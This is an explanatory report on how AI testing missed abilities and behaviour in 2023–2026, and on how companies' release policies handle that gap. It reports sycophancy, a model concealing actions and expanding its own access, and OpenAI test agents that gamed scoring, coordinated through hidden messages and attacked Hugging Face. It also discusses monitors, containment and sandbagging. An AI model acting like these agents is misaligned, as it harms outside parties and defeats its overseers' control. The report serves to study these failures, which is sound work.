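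In training, OpenAI had added a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The A/B test then judged the model by much the same kind of user approval. A model that has learned to win approval by flattery will do well in both, so the test was a poor check on the training. Adding more users to the test would have measured approval more precisely but would not have fixed this problem.

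Each change had also seemed to improve the model when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes made the model sycophantic only in combination.

OpenAI watched the first users for two days, and by Sunday 27 April it could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions placed before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

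A tester could easily have caught the sycophancy by describing the same bad business plan twice, once as his own and once as a stranger's, and checking whether the model's opinion of it changed. The failure was also partly one of judgement, because the specialists' unease had given OpenAI some evidence of the problem before launch. The company has since promised to add tests for sycophancy, to treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a launch even when the A/B results look good, and to let volunteers try some updates first.

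### Naming the author of a text, 2023–2026

Bing Chat and GPT-4o behaved badly in ways that any tester could have imagined. Identifying a writer from a short, unpublished text is more like GPT-3's step-by-step arithmetic, because both are abilities that users found by trying something odd.

Users of base models had reported for years that a model could sometimes identify the author of a text, an ability they nicknamed "truesight". Gwern's *‘truesight (stylometry)’ directory* (2023) lists dozens of papers and posts on this and related abilities, such as working out where someone took a photograph.

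In April 2026 the journalist Kelsey Piper brought the subject to a wider public. She had been privately testing new models by pasting in about 1,000 words of her unpublished writing and asking who wrote them. SFist's *Writer Discovers Claude Opus Can Identify Her From 125 Words* (2026) quotes her post of 17 April, in which she said that models generally gave "flattering wrong answers". Anthropic's new Claude Opus 4.7 correctly identified her as the author.

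Piper describes her tests in The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*. Opus 4.7 named her from 125 words of a draft political column, while ChatGPT guessed the columnist Matt Yglesias and Google's Gemini guessed the blogger Scott Alexander. Opus 4.7 also named her from a school progress report, a film review, about 500 words of a fantasy novel and a college application essay she had written 15 years earlier. She used a private mode with the memory feature off, repeated the test through Anthropic's programming interface, and had a friend try it on his own computer. ChatGPT also recognised her in the film review and the essay, so Opus 4.7 was not the only model with some of this ability.

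The wording of the request mattered, as it had with GPT-3. Piper told the model that more reasoning would dramatically improve its performance. For the college essay she needed a more forceful prompt, because Claude tended to refuse to identify a student. A tester who asked once and got a refusal would not have learned whether Claude could identify the writer. The model's explanations would not have helped a tester understand the ability either. One was that effective altruists were famously fond of the film she had reviewed, which she doubted.

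Other people soon got similar results. FlowingData's *Writing style as your digital fingerprint* (2026) quotes the columnist Megan McArdle, whom Claude identified from 1,132 words of an unpublished science fiction novel. In *Claude knows who you are*, Stevens (2026) reports that Claude reliably named him, although he considers himself one of the most minor personalities on the internet. He had cleared his settings, changed his name to "Unknown Visitor" and used a private chat. Two of the texts were posts from his own website, which may have been in the model's training data. But Claude also identified him from the instructions he normally gives it, after he had removed his location and his most distinctive preferences.

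None of these was a controlled experiment in which someone chose a set of authors in advance and counted the failures, and people whom a model fails to recognise have less reason to write about it. Piper did look for failures, and found that Opus 4.7 could not identify friends of hers who had published little under their own names, though it sometimes named other members of the same social circle.

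One reader of The Argument suggested a less impressive explanation, which was that the model may have learned from its training data that Piper plays this guessing game, and so guessed her whenever a text sounded a little like hers. At least one blogger did find that Opus 4.7 confidently attributed his post to Piper.

To settle this, a tester has to know how often the model names Piper when someone else is the author. Suppose 50 people write in a similar style, Piper is one of them, and each is equally likely to have written a given essay. Suppose also that the model always recognises her work. If it wrongly names her for 20 per cent of the others' essays, then an essay that it attributes to her has only a 9 per cent chance of being hers:

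1 / (1 + 49 × 0.20) = 0.09

If it wrongly names her for 1 per cent, the chance is 67 per cent. Her own successes fit either case. But the reader's explanation can't account for McArdle and Stevens, so the model very probably has some real ability to recognise authors. These reports don't show how reliable that ability is.

Anthropic could have measured the model's ability to name the writer of an unpublished passage with little effort before release, by collecting passages from a few hundred consenting writers, some well known and some not, and counting the right and wrong names the model gave. Piper found the ability soon after the model came out, using a test she already had. Her account doesn't establish that Anthropic was unaware of the ability, which counts as a surprise capability only if the company hadn't noticed it. The reports about base models had been public for years, so a developer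 who read them would have known to test for it.

### Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

Anthropic found the most important new ability of Claude Mythos Preview before the public could use the model. Early signs during training had suggested that the model would be unusually capable, so the company spent 24 hours reviewing its alignment before allowing staff to use it widely. It had not done this with any earlier model. The review went well, and staff got an early version on 24 February 2026.

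In the tests that followed, the model found flaws in major operating systems and web browsers that their makers did not know about, and wrote working attacks on them without human help. Anthropic said that it had not trained the model for this, and that the skill came with general improvements in programming and reasoning. It decided to give the model only to a small group of partners, for defensive work. Anthropic published its findings on 7 April, six weeks after its staff had started using the model.

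This was a success for testing, because the developer discovered an ability it had not set out to create in time to change the release. But the standard tests contributed little. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, explain that no existing public benchmark for writing attacks was hard enough to measure what Mythos Preview could do. Anthropic's staff instead asked the model to look for unknown flaws in real software and attack them, a task with no fixed list of answers.

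GPT-3 had scored badly at multiplication because it had to answer at once. With Mythos Preview, the benchmarks had too few difficult questions to measure the limits of its ability, just as a test for ten-year-olds cannot distinguish a ten-year-old who gets full marks from a professor of mathematics.

Within weeks, in May, Cheng and colleagues reported results on three harder benchmarks, two new academic ones and an updated one from Anthropic. All three use flaws that were already known.

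| Benchmark | Task | Mythos Preview | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Attack a browser component through 41 known flaws | Full control of the component in 21 cases | None with the same scaffold; 2 for one model with a private scaffold |
| ExploitGym | Attack widely used software through 898 known flaws | 157 successes through the intended flaw, 226 by any route | 15 and 36 for Claude Opus 4.6 |
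| SCONE-bench | Take money from 12 flawed financial programs, in simulation | $35 million | About $20 million for the next best |

These are estimates for particular conditions. The main ExploitGym test allowed two hours per task, and an attacker with more time might do better. It also switched off some of the software's defences, so an attacker who faces all of them might do worse. Anthropic ran the Claude models itself, though the ExploitBench team checked the transcripts. Only one other model took full control in ExploitBench, and it did so only with its own private scaffold, which is another sign that testing with a common scaffold can miss some ability.

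ExploitBench also gives an example of how experts can underestimate a model. Seunghyun Lee, one of its creators, had once discussed a plan of attack with another specialist, and the two had quickly dismissed it as too complex. Mythos Preview carried out that plan, which nobody had published.

The new benchmarks let later developers measure this skill precisely. They could not have helped anyone discover it, because they came after models had begun to show it. Similarly, a benchmark for the next unexpected skill may not exist until someone has noticed that skill.

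Testing worked less well on Mythos Preview's behaviour. The 24-hour review had found no reason to keep the model from staff, but problems appeared once they were using it. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) reports that the model would take misaligned actions to complete difficult tasks, and that earlier versions had, in rare cases, concealed what they were doing. Monitoring during training had found similar behaviour, such as a model giving itself more access to a computer after being blocked.

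The training tasks may be part of the cause. Anthropic screens them before training for flaws that would reward cheating. It found and fixed many flaws, but it missed some and trained the model on the tasks that contained them. Anthropic has not measured how often the screening fails.

The company nevertheless considers Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far. It rates the risk from misalignment as very low but higher than for earlier models. The two judgements are compatible. If a new model misbehaves half as often as the old one but does ten times as much damage each time, the expected damage is five times as high.

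A one-day review was unlikely to catch conduct this rare. Weeks of monitored use by staff provide a much larger sample and include real obstacles. Internal use is therefore a valuable test, but it exposes the company to the risk it is meant to detect.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack computer systems. During the test, some of the models attacked a real company, Hugging Face, which hosts models and data for AI developers.

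OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes most of the activity to a research model the company never intended to release, and a smaller part to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had switched off several safeguards that its products have and given some agents much more reasoning time than customers can get. Both choices help show the most a model can do, but they also made this test more dangerous.

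OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work alone and without internet access. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another on a shared internal service, and that they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face that began on 11 July. Some reasoned that the attack was outside their task and took part anyway.

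Many of these agents had tasks that they could not complete honestly, because the flaw they had to use did not allow an attack. OpenAI later found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These were 22 per cent of all the tasks, but 93 per cent of those that the agents discussed with one another.

The agents were trying to cheat the test. Within hours they worked out how to produce the correct answers, but they believed the scoring program would also check whether they had obtained them in the intended way. This was a reasonable guess, because ExploitGym's published rules include such a check. But as far as Wijk and colleagues know, OpenAI had not used the check, and the agents could simply have submitted their answers.

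The two reports differ somewhat on why the agents chose Hugging Face. OpenAI describes them as looking for solutions to their tasks, while Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents spent most of their effort learning how the scoring worked. This matters for test design, because hiding the solutions better would not remove a model's reason to tamper with the scoring.

A small test would probably have missed this behaviour. If one agent in 10,000 is inclined to start leaving messages for others, a test of 100 separate agents will almost certainly not include one, but a run of 20,000 probably will. Once that agent has left a message, others that would never have left the first one can find it and start leaving their own. Testing agents one at a time cannot show how they will respond to messages from hundreds of others.

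OpenAI had several warnings, though. According to its technical report, on 8 May an agent with an impossible task tried to get round the network restrictions. Within days, agents in training were leaving each other notes. Around 26 May an internal team saw the notes and forbidden internet access. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, but the staff on duty advised that there was no need to stop it. In early July the agents' activity put the shared service out of action. OpenAI closed the gaps it had found and resumed the tests on 7 July, but the next day agents found another way to communicate.

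Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026). OpenAI found this out on 20 July, after an alert about other activity on its own systems. That was a week after the attack ended and 73 days after the first sign. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some signs and failed to act on others.

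After the attack, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises systems outside its task during ExploitGym. It also reviewed the records of earlier training and found that cheating and attempts to break through the environment's limits had become more common as training went on, and that training had sometimes rewarded them. OpenAI could therefore have built a propensity test before July, and the records contained the evidence for building one. It is less certain that anyone would have thought to include agents working together.

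In preliminary experiments with the new test, the instructions and scaffold that OpenAI uses in its products reduced the behaviour more than a hundredfold. This lowers the risk for each customer, but a company that runs models on a huge scale could still see many failures. If 3 per cent of runs went wrong without these measures, a hundredfold reduction would still leave 300 failures in every million runs.

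The outside evidence has limits. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and concentrated on one week in July. They relied on AI models to read most of the transcripts. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though they state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. Readers commenting on the forum version, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, objected to the narrow scope and to OpenAI's control over the text. The narrow scope is the more serious problem for explaining the attack, because the behaviour had developed in training during May, outside the period the investigators were asked to study.

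### Capability, propensity and containment

Capability testing failed in some of these episodes and propensity testing in others. In the last one, containment also failed, so models under test affected systems that their developer meant to keep out of reach.

| Episode | When the developer or users noticed | What failed | Would a feasible test have caught it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | About a week after launch | Propensity testing | Probably, with long conversations |
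| GPT-4o update | Within three days | Propensity testing, then the decision to launch | Yes, with a simple test for flattery |
| Identifying authors | Soon after Opus 4.7 came out | Capability testing, if Anthropic did not know | Yes, with unpublished texts |
| Mythos Preview: writing attacks | Before general release | Existing benchmarks, but not testing as a whole | Yes, and open-ended testing did |
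| Mythos Preview: conduct | During internal use | Propensity testing | Unlikely in one day |
| OpenAI's agents | 73 days after the first sign | Containment, monitoring and propensity testing | In part |

Of these cases, only the identification of authors closely resembles what happened with GPT-3. A test gives only a lower bound on ability, but that does not explain Bing Chat or GPT-4o, because people already knew that a language model could insult or flatter them. Better elicitation would not have helped Microsoft or OpenAI. They needed tests that were more like real use, with longer conversations for Bing Chat and a measure other than the user's approval for GPT-4o.

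Bowman wrote about surprises in general, so his sentence covers both of these cases. But they are weak evidence that surprises are unavoidable, because in each, one fairly obvious test was missing. They are stronger evidence that companies under pressure to release a product will leave out obvious tests, which better elicitation methods would not prevent.

The attack on Hugging Face differs from the earlier cases because OpenAI already suspected that its models could break into computer systems and was running ExploitGym to measure how well. But it relied on a barrier that models skilled enough at breaking in could get through. A developer has to decide how strongly to contain a model before the test has measured its ability, so underestimating that ability can also make the test itself unsafe.

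## 2019–2026: how release rules have dealt with what tests miss

Developers restricted access to their models before they had any written rules about dangerous abilities. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2 but published only the smallest version, because it feared that people would use the larger ones to mass-produce deceptive text. It published larger versions over the following months and the full model in November. This was an early staged release, in which a developer widens access as it gathers evidence. The approach could reveal an unknown ability before the full release only if someone noticed it in a smaller version, and OpenAI could not take back anything it had published.

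OpenAI released GPT-3 through an API in 2020, which let it watch how people used the model and cut off their access. It didn't need to know every ability in advance, as long as it noticed any dangerous one in time.

Neither arrangement specified a test result that would stop a release, but the first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, published in September 2023, did. It required the company to adopt stricter safeguards if a model reached a certain level of ability, and to pause training until it had them. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months, according to Anthropic's announcement of version 3.0 (2026).

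A rule like this fails if the tests miss the ability. Anthropic acknowledged the problem in the first version, writing that "it is not currently possible to truly upper-bound the capabilities of generative models". Bowman, who worked there, had made much the same point five months earlier. Companies have since tried several ways to make their rules depend less on a single test.

### Testing as hard as an attacker would

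Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), testers try to get as much out of a model as an attacker could. They use the highest settings, the best available scaffolds and a version of the model that rarely refuses dangerous requests. If OpenAI plans to publish the model's parameters, testers should also fine-tune it, since an attacker could do the same.

OpenAI adds that scaffolds and elicitation keep improving, so it regards any one-time test result as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what may emerge in real use. This accepts Bowman's argument, but OpenAI gives no figure for how far real ability may exceed the lower bound. If a model stays below the thresholds in the automated tests, the company's safety advisers may still conclude from such a result that the model lacks the dangerous ability and recommend no further action.

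Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required the company to show that researchers with resources comparable to a realistic attacker's could not get sufficiently useful results from the model. The researchers had to assume that someone might steal the model, so they tested versions without safety training. At a minimum, they had to fine-tune the model to follow instructions, use tools and refuse less often.

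Both companies want their testers to have every method that attackers have. This covers elicitation methods known at the time of the test, but not methods invented later or behaviour that nobody has thought to test. One of OpenAI's conditions for closely tracking an area of ability is that the company can measure it, so an ability nobody has imagined can't qualify.

OpenAI also considers models that recognise a test and do badly on purpose. It proposes finding an elicitation method that overcomes this, or else assuming a cautious upper limit for what the model would have scored without holding back. To set that limit, the tester must estimate what the model is hiding, which is hard unless the tester planted the ability.

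Companies don't always test as thoroughly as their policies require. Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy in October 2024. Anthropic (2026) records in its log of changes that some of its tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as taking the best of several attempts or using chain-of-thought prompting, which AI Dungeon players had been using more than four years before the review.

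Anthropic said the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low. One of its employees, commenting on *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, said instead that there had been significant under-elicitation, but that the models were so far from the thresholds that better elicitation was unlikely to take them across. The employee's account is more useful because it separates the quality of the test from the safety of the decision. A poor test can still support a release if the model scores far enough below the danger level.

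### Margins and repeat tests

Anthropic's first policy set a safety margin in effective compute, which counts improvements in training methods as well as extra computation. The company designed its tests to give a warning at about a sixth of the effective compute at which it expected danger, and it repeated them after every fourfold increase.

If the danger level is 600 units, the tests give a warning at 100. A model at 99 units passes and can then grow fourfold, to 396 units, before the next test, still about a third below the danger level. The sixfold margin was larger than the fourfold interval between tests so that training could continue safely while the testers worked.

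The margin also had to allow for better elicitation, and it may have been too small for that. Davidson and colleagues estimated that chain-of-thought prompting improved results on many tests as much as using more than nine times the training compute would. If testers had left out a technique that strong, a model they placed at 99 units could have performed like one at almost 900. Even if the true gain was smaller, one missed technique could plausibly have used up the whole margin.

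Anthropic also repeated its tests every three months to account for new tools and fine-tuning methods. In October 2024 it extended the interval to six months. According to *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critical review of the change, Anthropic explained that the shorter interval had forced teams to test often instead of testing well. Its most recent tests had finished three days late because staff were still improving their elicitation. The longer interval, however, leaves more time for new capabilities to go undetected between tests. Even three months would have been too long to catch a discovery like the players', who needed only about five weeks to find out what GPT-3 could do.

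The company dropped the sixfold margin at the same time. It admitted that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish that margin, and that its techniques couldn't predict a margin with confidence. Researchers had the same difficulty forecasting abilities from smaller models.

| Version of Anthropic's policy | What sets off a new assessment | Allowance for what tests miss |
|---|---|---|
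| 1.0 (September 2023) | A fourfold rise in effective compute, or three months | A sixfold margin in effective compute |
| 2.0 to 2.2 (from October 2024) | A fourfold rise in effective compute, or six months of improvements in elicitation | Some headroom, with no figure |
| 3.0 onwards (from February 2026) | A public risk report every three to six months | A reasoned assessment of the remaining risk |

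Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to judge whether a model was unlikely to reach a threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". That wording excludes what happened with GPT-3, where the surprising advance was a new way to write a prompt. It accurately reflects what the tests could support, but anyone relying on the result also had to assume that no such advance would come before the next test.

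OpenAI's 2025 framework sets no fixed interval for reassessing its tests. The company promises to do so as needed, and to apply the framework again after a significant change in how people can use a model, such as a major new feature or permission to fine-tune it. Reapplying the framework directly addresses the problem of changing conditions, but only if someone recognises the change as significant.

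Google DeepMind's framework leaves more to the company's discretion. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* compares twelve companies' policies and finds that only Google DeepMind's covers all four main risk areas it looked for: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and automated AI research. But the reviewers gave it 20 per cent overall, compared with 34 for Anthropic and 33 for OpenAI, and criticised phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". Unlike a requirement to test every six months, such wording gives outsiders no way to check whether the company should have acted.

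Safety margins and repeat tests both help when someone finds a better way to draw out a model's capabilities after release. Repeat tests also help when the conditions of use change. Neither reveals a behaviour that no test covers, and a model that detects it is being tested may do so again when the developer repeats the test.

### When a developer cannot rule an ability out

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy also required the company to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below it. In a footnote, Anthropic predicted a long period in which it could neither show that its models were close to a threshold nor satisfy itself that they weren't.

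This rule is the best answer to Bowman's argument in any of these policies, because it doesn't require the tester to find the ability. An inconclusive test leads to more protection whether the cause is poor elicitation, rare behaviour or a model that recognises the test. But testers must recognise that the result is inconclusive, and the rule covers only abilities on the company's list.

Anthropic introduced its stricter safeguards for some models in May 2025. By February 2026 it had found the thresholds harder to use than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were still ambiguous. It also notes that more powerful models are available by the time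 such trials end.

The same thing happened with automated research when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. The company judged that the model could not yet do all the work of one of its junior researchers, but said it was becoming harder to rule out that ability with confidence. The assessment relied more on subjective judgement than the company would have liked, so it published a separate report on the risk that the model would sabotage its work.

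Partly because of these difficulties, Anthropic rewrote the policy as version 3.0 in February 2026. Until then, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic had promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. The new version separates what the company will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic no longer promises to carry out the industry-wide measures alone.

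Anthropic argues that risk depends on every developer. If a careful company stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful company can no longer do useful safety research. thezvi objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises on which people had based important decisions. A pause by one company may achieve little, but outsiders cannot rely much on a promise that lapses when it becomes hard to keep. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, which is weaker than a commitment to do so.

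OpenAI's 2025 framework has a similar exception. It lets the company relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

Anthropic has replaced the old triggers with published risk reports that cover all its public models. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, also requires it to publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. It must publish the same kind of analysis within 30 days of deciding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than those it has already analysed. Each risk report must explain the evidence, the safeguards and why the benefits justify the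 remaining risk.

The new triggers require Anthropic to publish an argument rather than run tests, as the old ones did. An argument can draw on more evidence, including how people have used older models, but its value depends on who checks it. Outside review is required only when a report covers a model capable of automating AI research and omits information readers would need to judge the risk. A trust that helps oversee the company can also request a review.

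### Watching a model in use

A developer that keeps a model on its own computers can continue to look for problems after release. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy required the company to decide in advance what evidence would show that a protected model was operating within the accepted level of risk, and then review its performance regularly. In an example from the plan the company published in October 2024, a small, cheap model scans conversations quickly and passes anything suspicious to a more capable model, and people examine the difficult cases.

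Monitoring is the best of these methods for finding rare behaviour. If a model does something dangerous once in 10 million uses, a test of 1,000 prompts will almost certainly miss it, but 100 million real uses will contain about ten cases. A monitor that recognises 80 per cent of them will catch about eight. If it also wrongly flags one harmless use in 100,000, staff will have to find those eight among about 1,000 false alarms.

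Monitoring also covers new prompts and new conditions of use as they appear, and it shows how a model behaves outside tests. Its main weakness is that developers need some idea of what to look for. A program that searches for questions about weapons would not have flagged Kelsey Piper asking Claude who had written her essay. Harm may also occur before anyone reads the alert. And a developer cannot monitor a model that someone has stolen or downloaded. Anthropic warned in both its 2023 and 2025 policies that a model with published parameters might never pass its tests against misuse, because users could remove the safeguards by fine-tuning.

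None of the twelve companies commits to a process for finding unknown kinds of risk, and the reviewers scored them all between 0 and 10 per cent on this point. Amazon and the Emirati company G42 mention that adversarial testing may reveal new risks, and NVIDIA mentions testing for "emerging risks", but none of the three explains how it would look for them. AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, a summary of OpenAI's first policy (December 2023), says the policy established a process for identifying unknown risks. By the reviewers' standards, little of that process remained in the 2025 version.

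These scores measure what companies promise, and some companies do more than they promise. The reviewers point out that Anthropic had described open-ended testing in 2022 without committing to it in its policy. Open-ended work also revealed how well Mythos Preview could attack software. But a company under pressure to release a model can drop a practice it never promised to continue.

### What the law requires

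The European Union comes closer to requiring such a search. Its AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, and these developers can sign a code of practice to show that they comply. The code calls for open-ended testing to find unexpected behaviour and for monitoring after release. Signatories must also give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets the code's criteria. The European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's duties on these developers, including with fines, since August 2026.

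Most company policies neglect behaviour that nobody has written a test for. Open-ended testing addresses this, and the law can require a developer to do it, but can't guarantee that the developer will find anything. A regulator will also find it hard to tell a serious search from a token one unless the developer reports how much effort it made and how often its methods find abilities deliberately planted in a model.

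California relies more on what companies say about themselves. Its law SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, including how they handle models used only inside the company. A developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, though *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that it is unclear what counts as a violation. The fines give published promises some legal weight, but also give companies a reason to make fewer and vaguer ones. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* now serves as the company's published framework for both California and the EU.

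New York's RAISE Act, which also requires frontier developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

In September 2026 OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, according to Reuters. Anthropic recommends that outside bodies decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough. As under Anthropic's old policy, a failed attempt to elicit an ability would not be enough, and the developer would also have to explain why users were unlikely to do better.

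### Release decisions in 2026

Several major release decisions in 2026 depended less on showing that a model lacked an ability than on controlling who could use it. Anthropic restricted its release of Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, and later announced that it was extending the project to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries. The company restricted the release on its own judgement, and no threshold in its policy seems to have required it to. Version 2.2 of the policy had listed cyberattacks only as an area to investigate, and the table of thresholds in version 3.4 still has no row for them.

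Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the highest level for cyberattacks, Critical, if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and write working attacks on them without human help. The 2025 version requires OpenAI to stop developing such a model until it has specified safeguards strong enough for that level. On 7 August 2026 the company said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical, and paused internal work on the model where that work did not meet stronger controls, Reuters reported. It did so before establishing that the model had reached that level.

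On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra was its first model at the Critical level, and it began releasing the model two days later. The public version refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full abilities. This protects the public as long as users can't get round the refusals, but testing can't rule out a way round them, just as it can't rule out an undiscovered ability.

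OpenAI's next two decisions concerned what its models tend to do. On 20 September an agent in a training run got past a network filter and questioned an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India. OpenAI stopped the run, then paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it had added safeguards. On 28 September Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. In that case the tests found the problem before release. A pause gives a developer time to improve its containment and tests, but it doesn't by itself reveal anything new about the model.

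Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed on 12 September that outside evaluators should work inside AI companies, and committed Anthropic to doing so. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, and Transluce's six-week placement there followed in November. Evaluators inside a company may be able to read training records and watch how staff use a model, so they can find behaviour that no standard test covers and compare how the model acts in tests and in real work. They can't anticipate a prompting technique that users invent after the evaluators have left.

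## Deciding on release when some abilities are unknown

No known test can prove that a model has no unknown dangerous abilities, so a developer who waits for proof will never release anything. The developer has to judge how likely such an ability is and how much harm it would do before anyone could stop it. Testing mostly helps with estimating the likelihood, while the way the developer releases the model mostly affects how much harm the ability would do.

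### What a passed test is worth

In the invented case used earlier, a developer sees a 10 per cent chance that a model has some dangerous ability. If its tests would catch the ability 80 per cent of the time, a pass lowers the chance to 2.2 per cent. If the tests don't cover abilities of this kind, the model passes whether or not it has the ability, so the chance stays at 10 per cent. If the developer thinks it equally likely that the tests do and don't cover the ability, a pass lowers the chance to about 6 per cent.

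Whether 2 per cent is low enough depends on how the possible harm compares with the benefit. At 2.2 per cent, the odds are 45 to 1 that the model lacks the ability, so releasing it does more good than harm on average if the harm from a dangerous model would be less than 45 times the benefit of a safe one. At 10 per cent, the harm has to be less than nine times the benefit. A model that might flatter its users easily meets both conditions. One that might help an amateur start a pandemic probably meets neither, and better tests for known dangers would not lower the 10 per cent. The developer can still limit the harm that a mistaken release would do.

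### How a small release limits the damage

Suppose, again only for illustration, that a released model has an unknown dangerous ability. One use in a million does harm, and one in 10 million leads someone to notice the ability and report it. On average, 10 harmful uses will occur before the discovery, which will take 2.4 hours at 100 million uses a day and 10 days at 1 million a day. A smaller release would therefore delay the discovery without reducing the average harm done before it.

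The benefit of a small release comes after someone discovers the ability. If the developer then takes three days to confirm the report and block the ability, the large release leads to 300 more harmful uses and the small one to 3 more.

| Release | Average time to discovery | Harmful uses before discovery | Harmful uses during the response | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million uses a day | 2.4 hours | 10 | 300 | 310 |
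| 1 million uses a day | 10 days | 10 | 3 | 13 |
| 1 million a day, by testers who notice the ability ten times as often | 1 day | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 1 million a day, by vetted users who do harm a tenth as often | 10 days | 1 | 0.3 | 1.3 |

A faster response helps in the same way. If the developer of the large release could block the ability in three hours, the release would add about 12 harmful uses instead of 300.

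Who can use a model matters as well as how many people can. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) points out that the same question can be harmless or harmful depending on who asks it and why, and proposes giving risky answers only to verified users. Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview worked on a similar principle. The objection is that limiting access could consolidate power over AI, a concern raised by the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, in *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power*.

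Vetting testers may also exclude the people most likely to discover unknown abilities. Respectable professionals will do less harm, but they may try fewer strange things. A developer choosing trusted testers in 2020 would hardly have picked the anonymous gamers who were asking a "Wise Wolf" character to do arithmetic.

If a small release reveals no unknown ability, that can also lower the estimated chance that one exists, including one that the tests don't cover. If an ability would be discovered in one use in 10 million, there is only a 5 per cent chance that 30 million uses would pass without a discovery. After 30 days at 1 million uses a day without a discovery, the 10 per cent chance that the ability exists would fall to about half a per cent, and the developer could widen access with more confidence.

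Nobody knows the real discovery rate, though. If it were one in 100 million, the same 30 days would lower the chance only to about 8 per cent. Early users may also differ from later ones. Jones and colleagues note that data from a trial release can partly correct the mismatch between test questions and real ones, but can't account for changes over time.

### Learning from wide use

Dario Amodei, a research director at OpenAI before he co-founded Anthropic, once said that you can't discover some of a model's abilities until you "deploy it to a million people." *Emergent capabilities of large foundation models often surprise their creators* (Matuschak, 2023) quotes a news report that gives the context. OpenAI had found unexpected abilities while training GPT-3, such as speaking Italian and writing Python. After the release, a user's tweet showed that the model could also build websites in JavaScript.

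People cite Amodei's remark about needing a million users to discover some of a model's abilities as an argument for wide release. But in the same report he also worried that he could make a model very good at cyberattacks without knowing it. GPT-3's step-by-step arithmetic took fewer than a million people to discover, since game players and other early users found it while OpenAI was still admitting people gradually.

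In *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI says it once expected advanced AI to arrive in a single leap, and that the only way to prepare for this was to treat existing systems as more dangerous than they seemed, as it did with GPT-2. It now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, each of which teaches people how to make the next one safe. On this view, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety", and society gets time to adapt. After about two years of offering its models through an API, OpenAI also reported that misuse often took different forms from those it had feared most, so a laboratory that tested only for the feared forms would have missed the others.

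Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, turns the argument into a model with two periods. Using an AI system brings a benefit b in each period and, if the system is harmful, a larger damage d. Society thinks the chance of harm is μ, and can find out only by using the system. The more widely people use it in the first period, the more likely they are to see the harm before the second. If society can withdraw the system at that point, a full release is worth

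b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b,

where δ is slightly below 1 because later benefits count for less. The last term is the benefit of continuing if the system turns out to be safe.

If the benefit is 1, the damage is 5, the chance of harm is 20 per cent and δ is 0.9, the first period breaks even on average (1 − 0.20 × 5 = 0). The whole release is still worth 0.72, because society keeps the system only if it proves safe. Gans shows that partial release is never best in this case. Society should either release the system fully and learn as fast as possible, or not release it at all if the chance of harm is too high.

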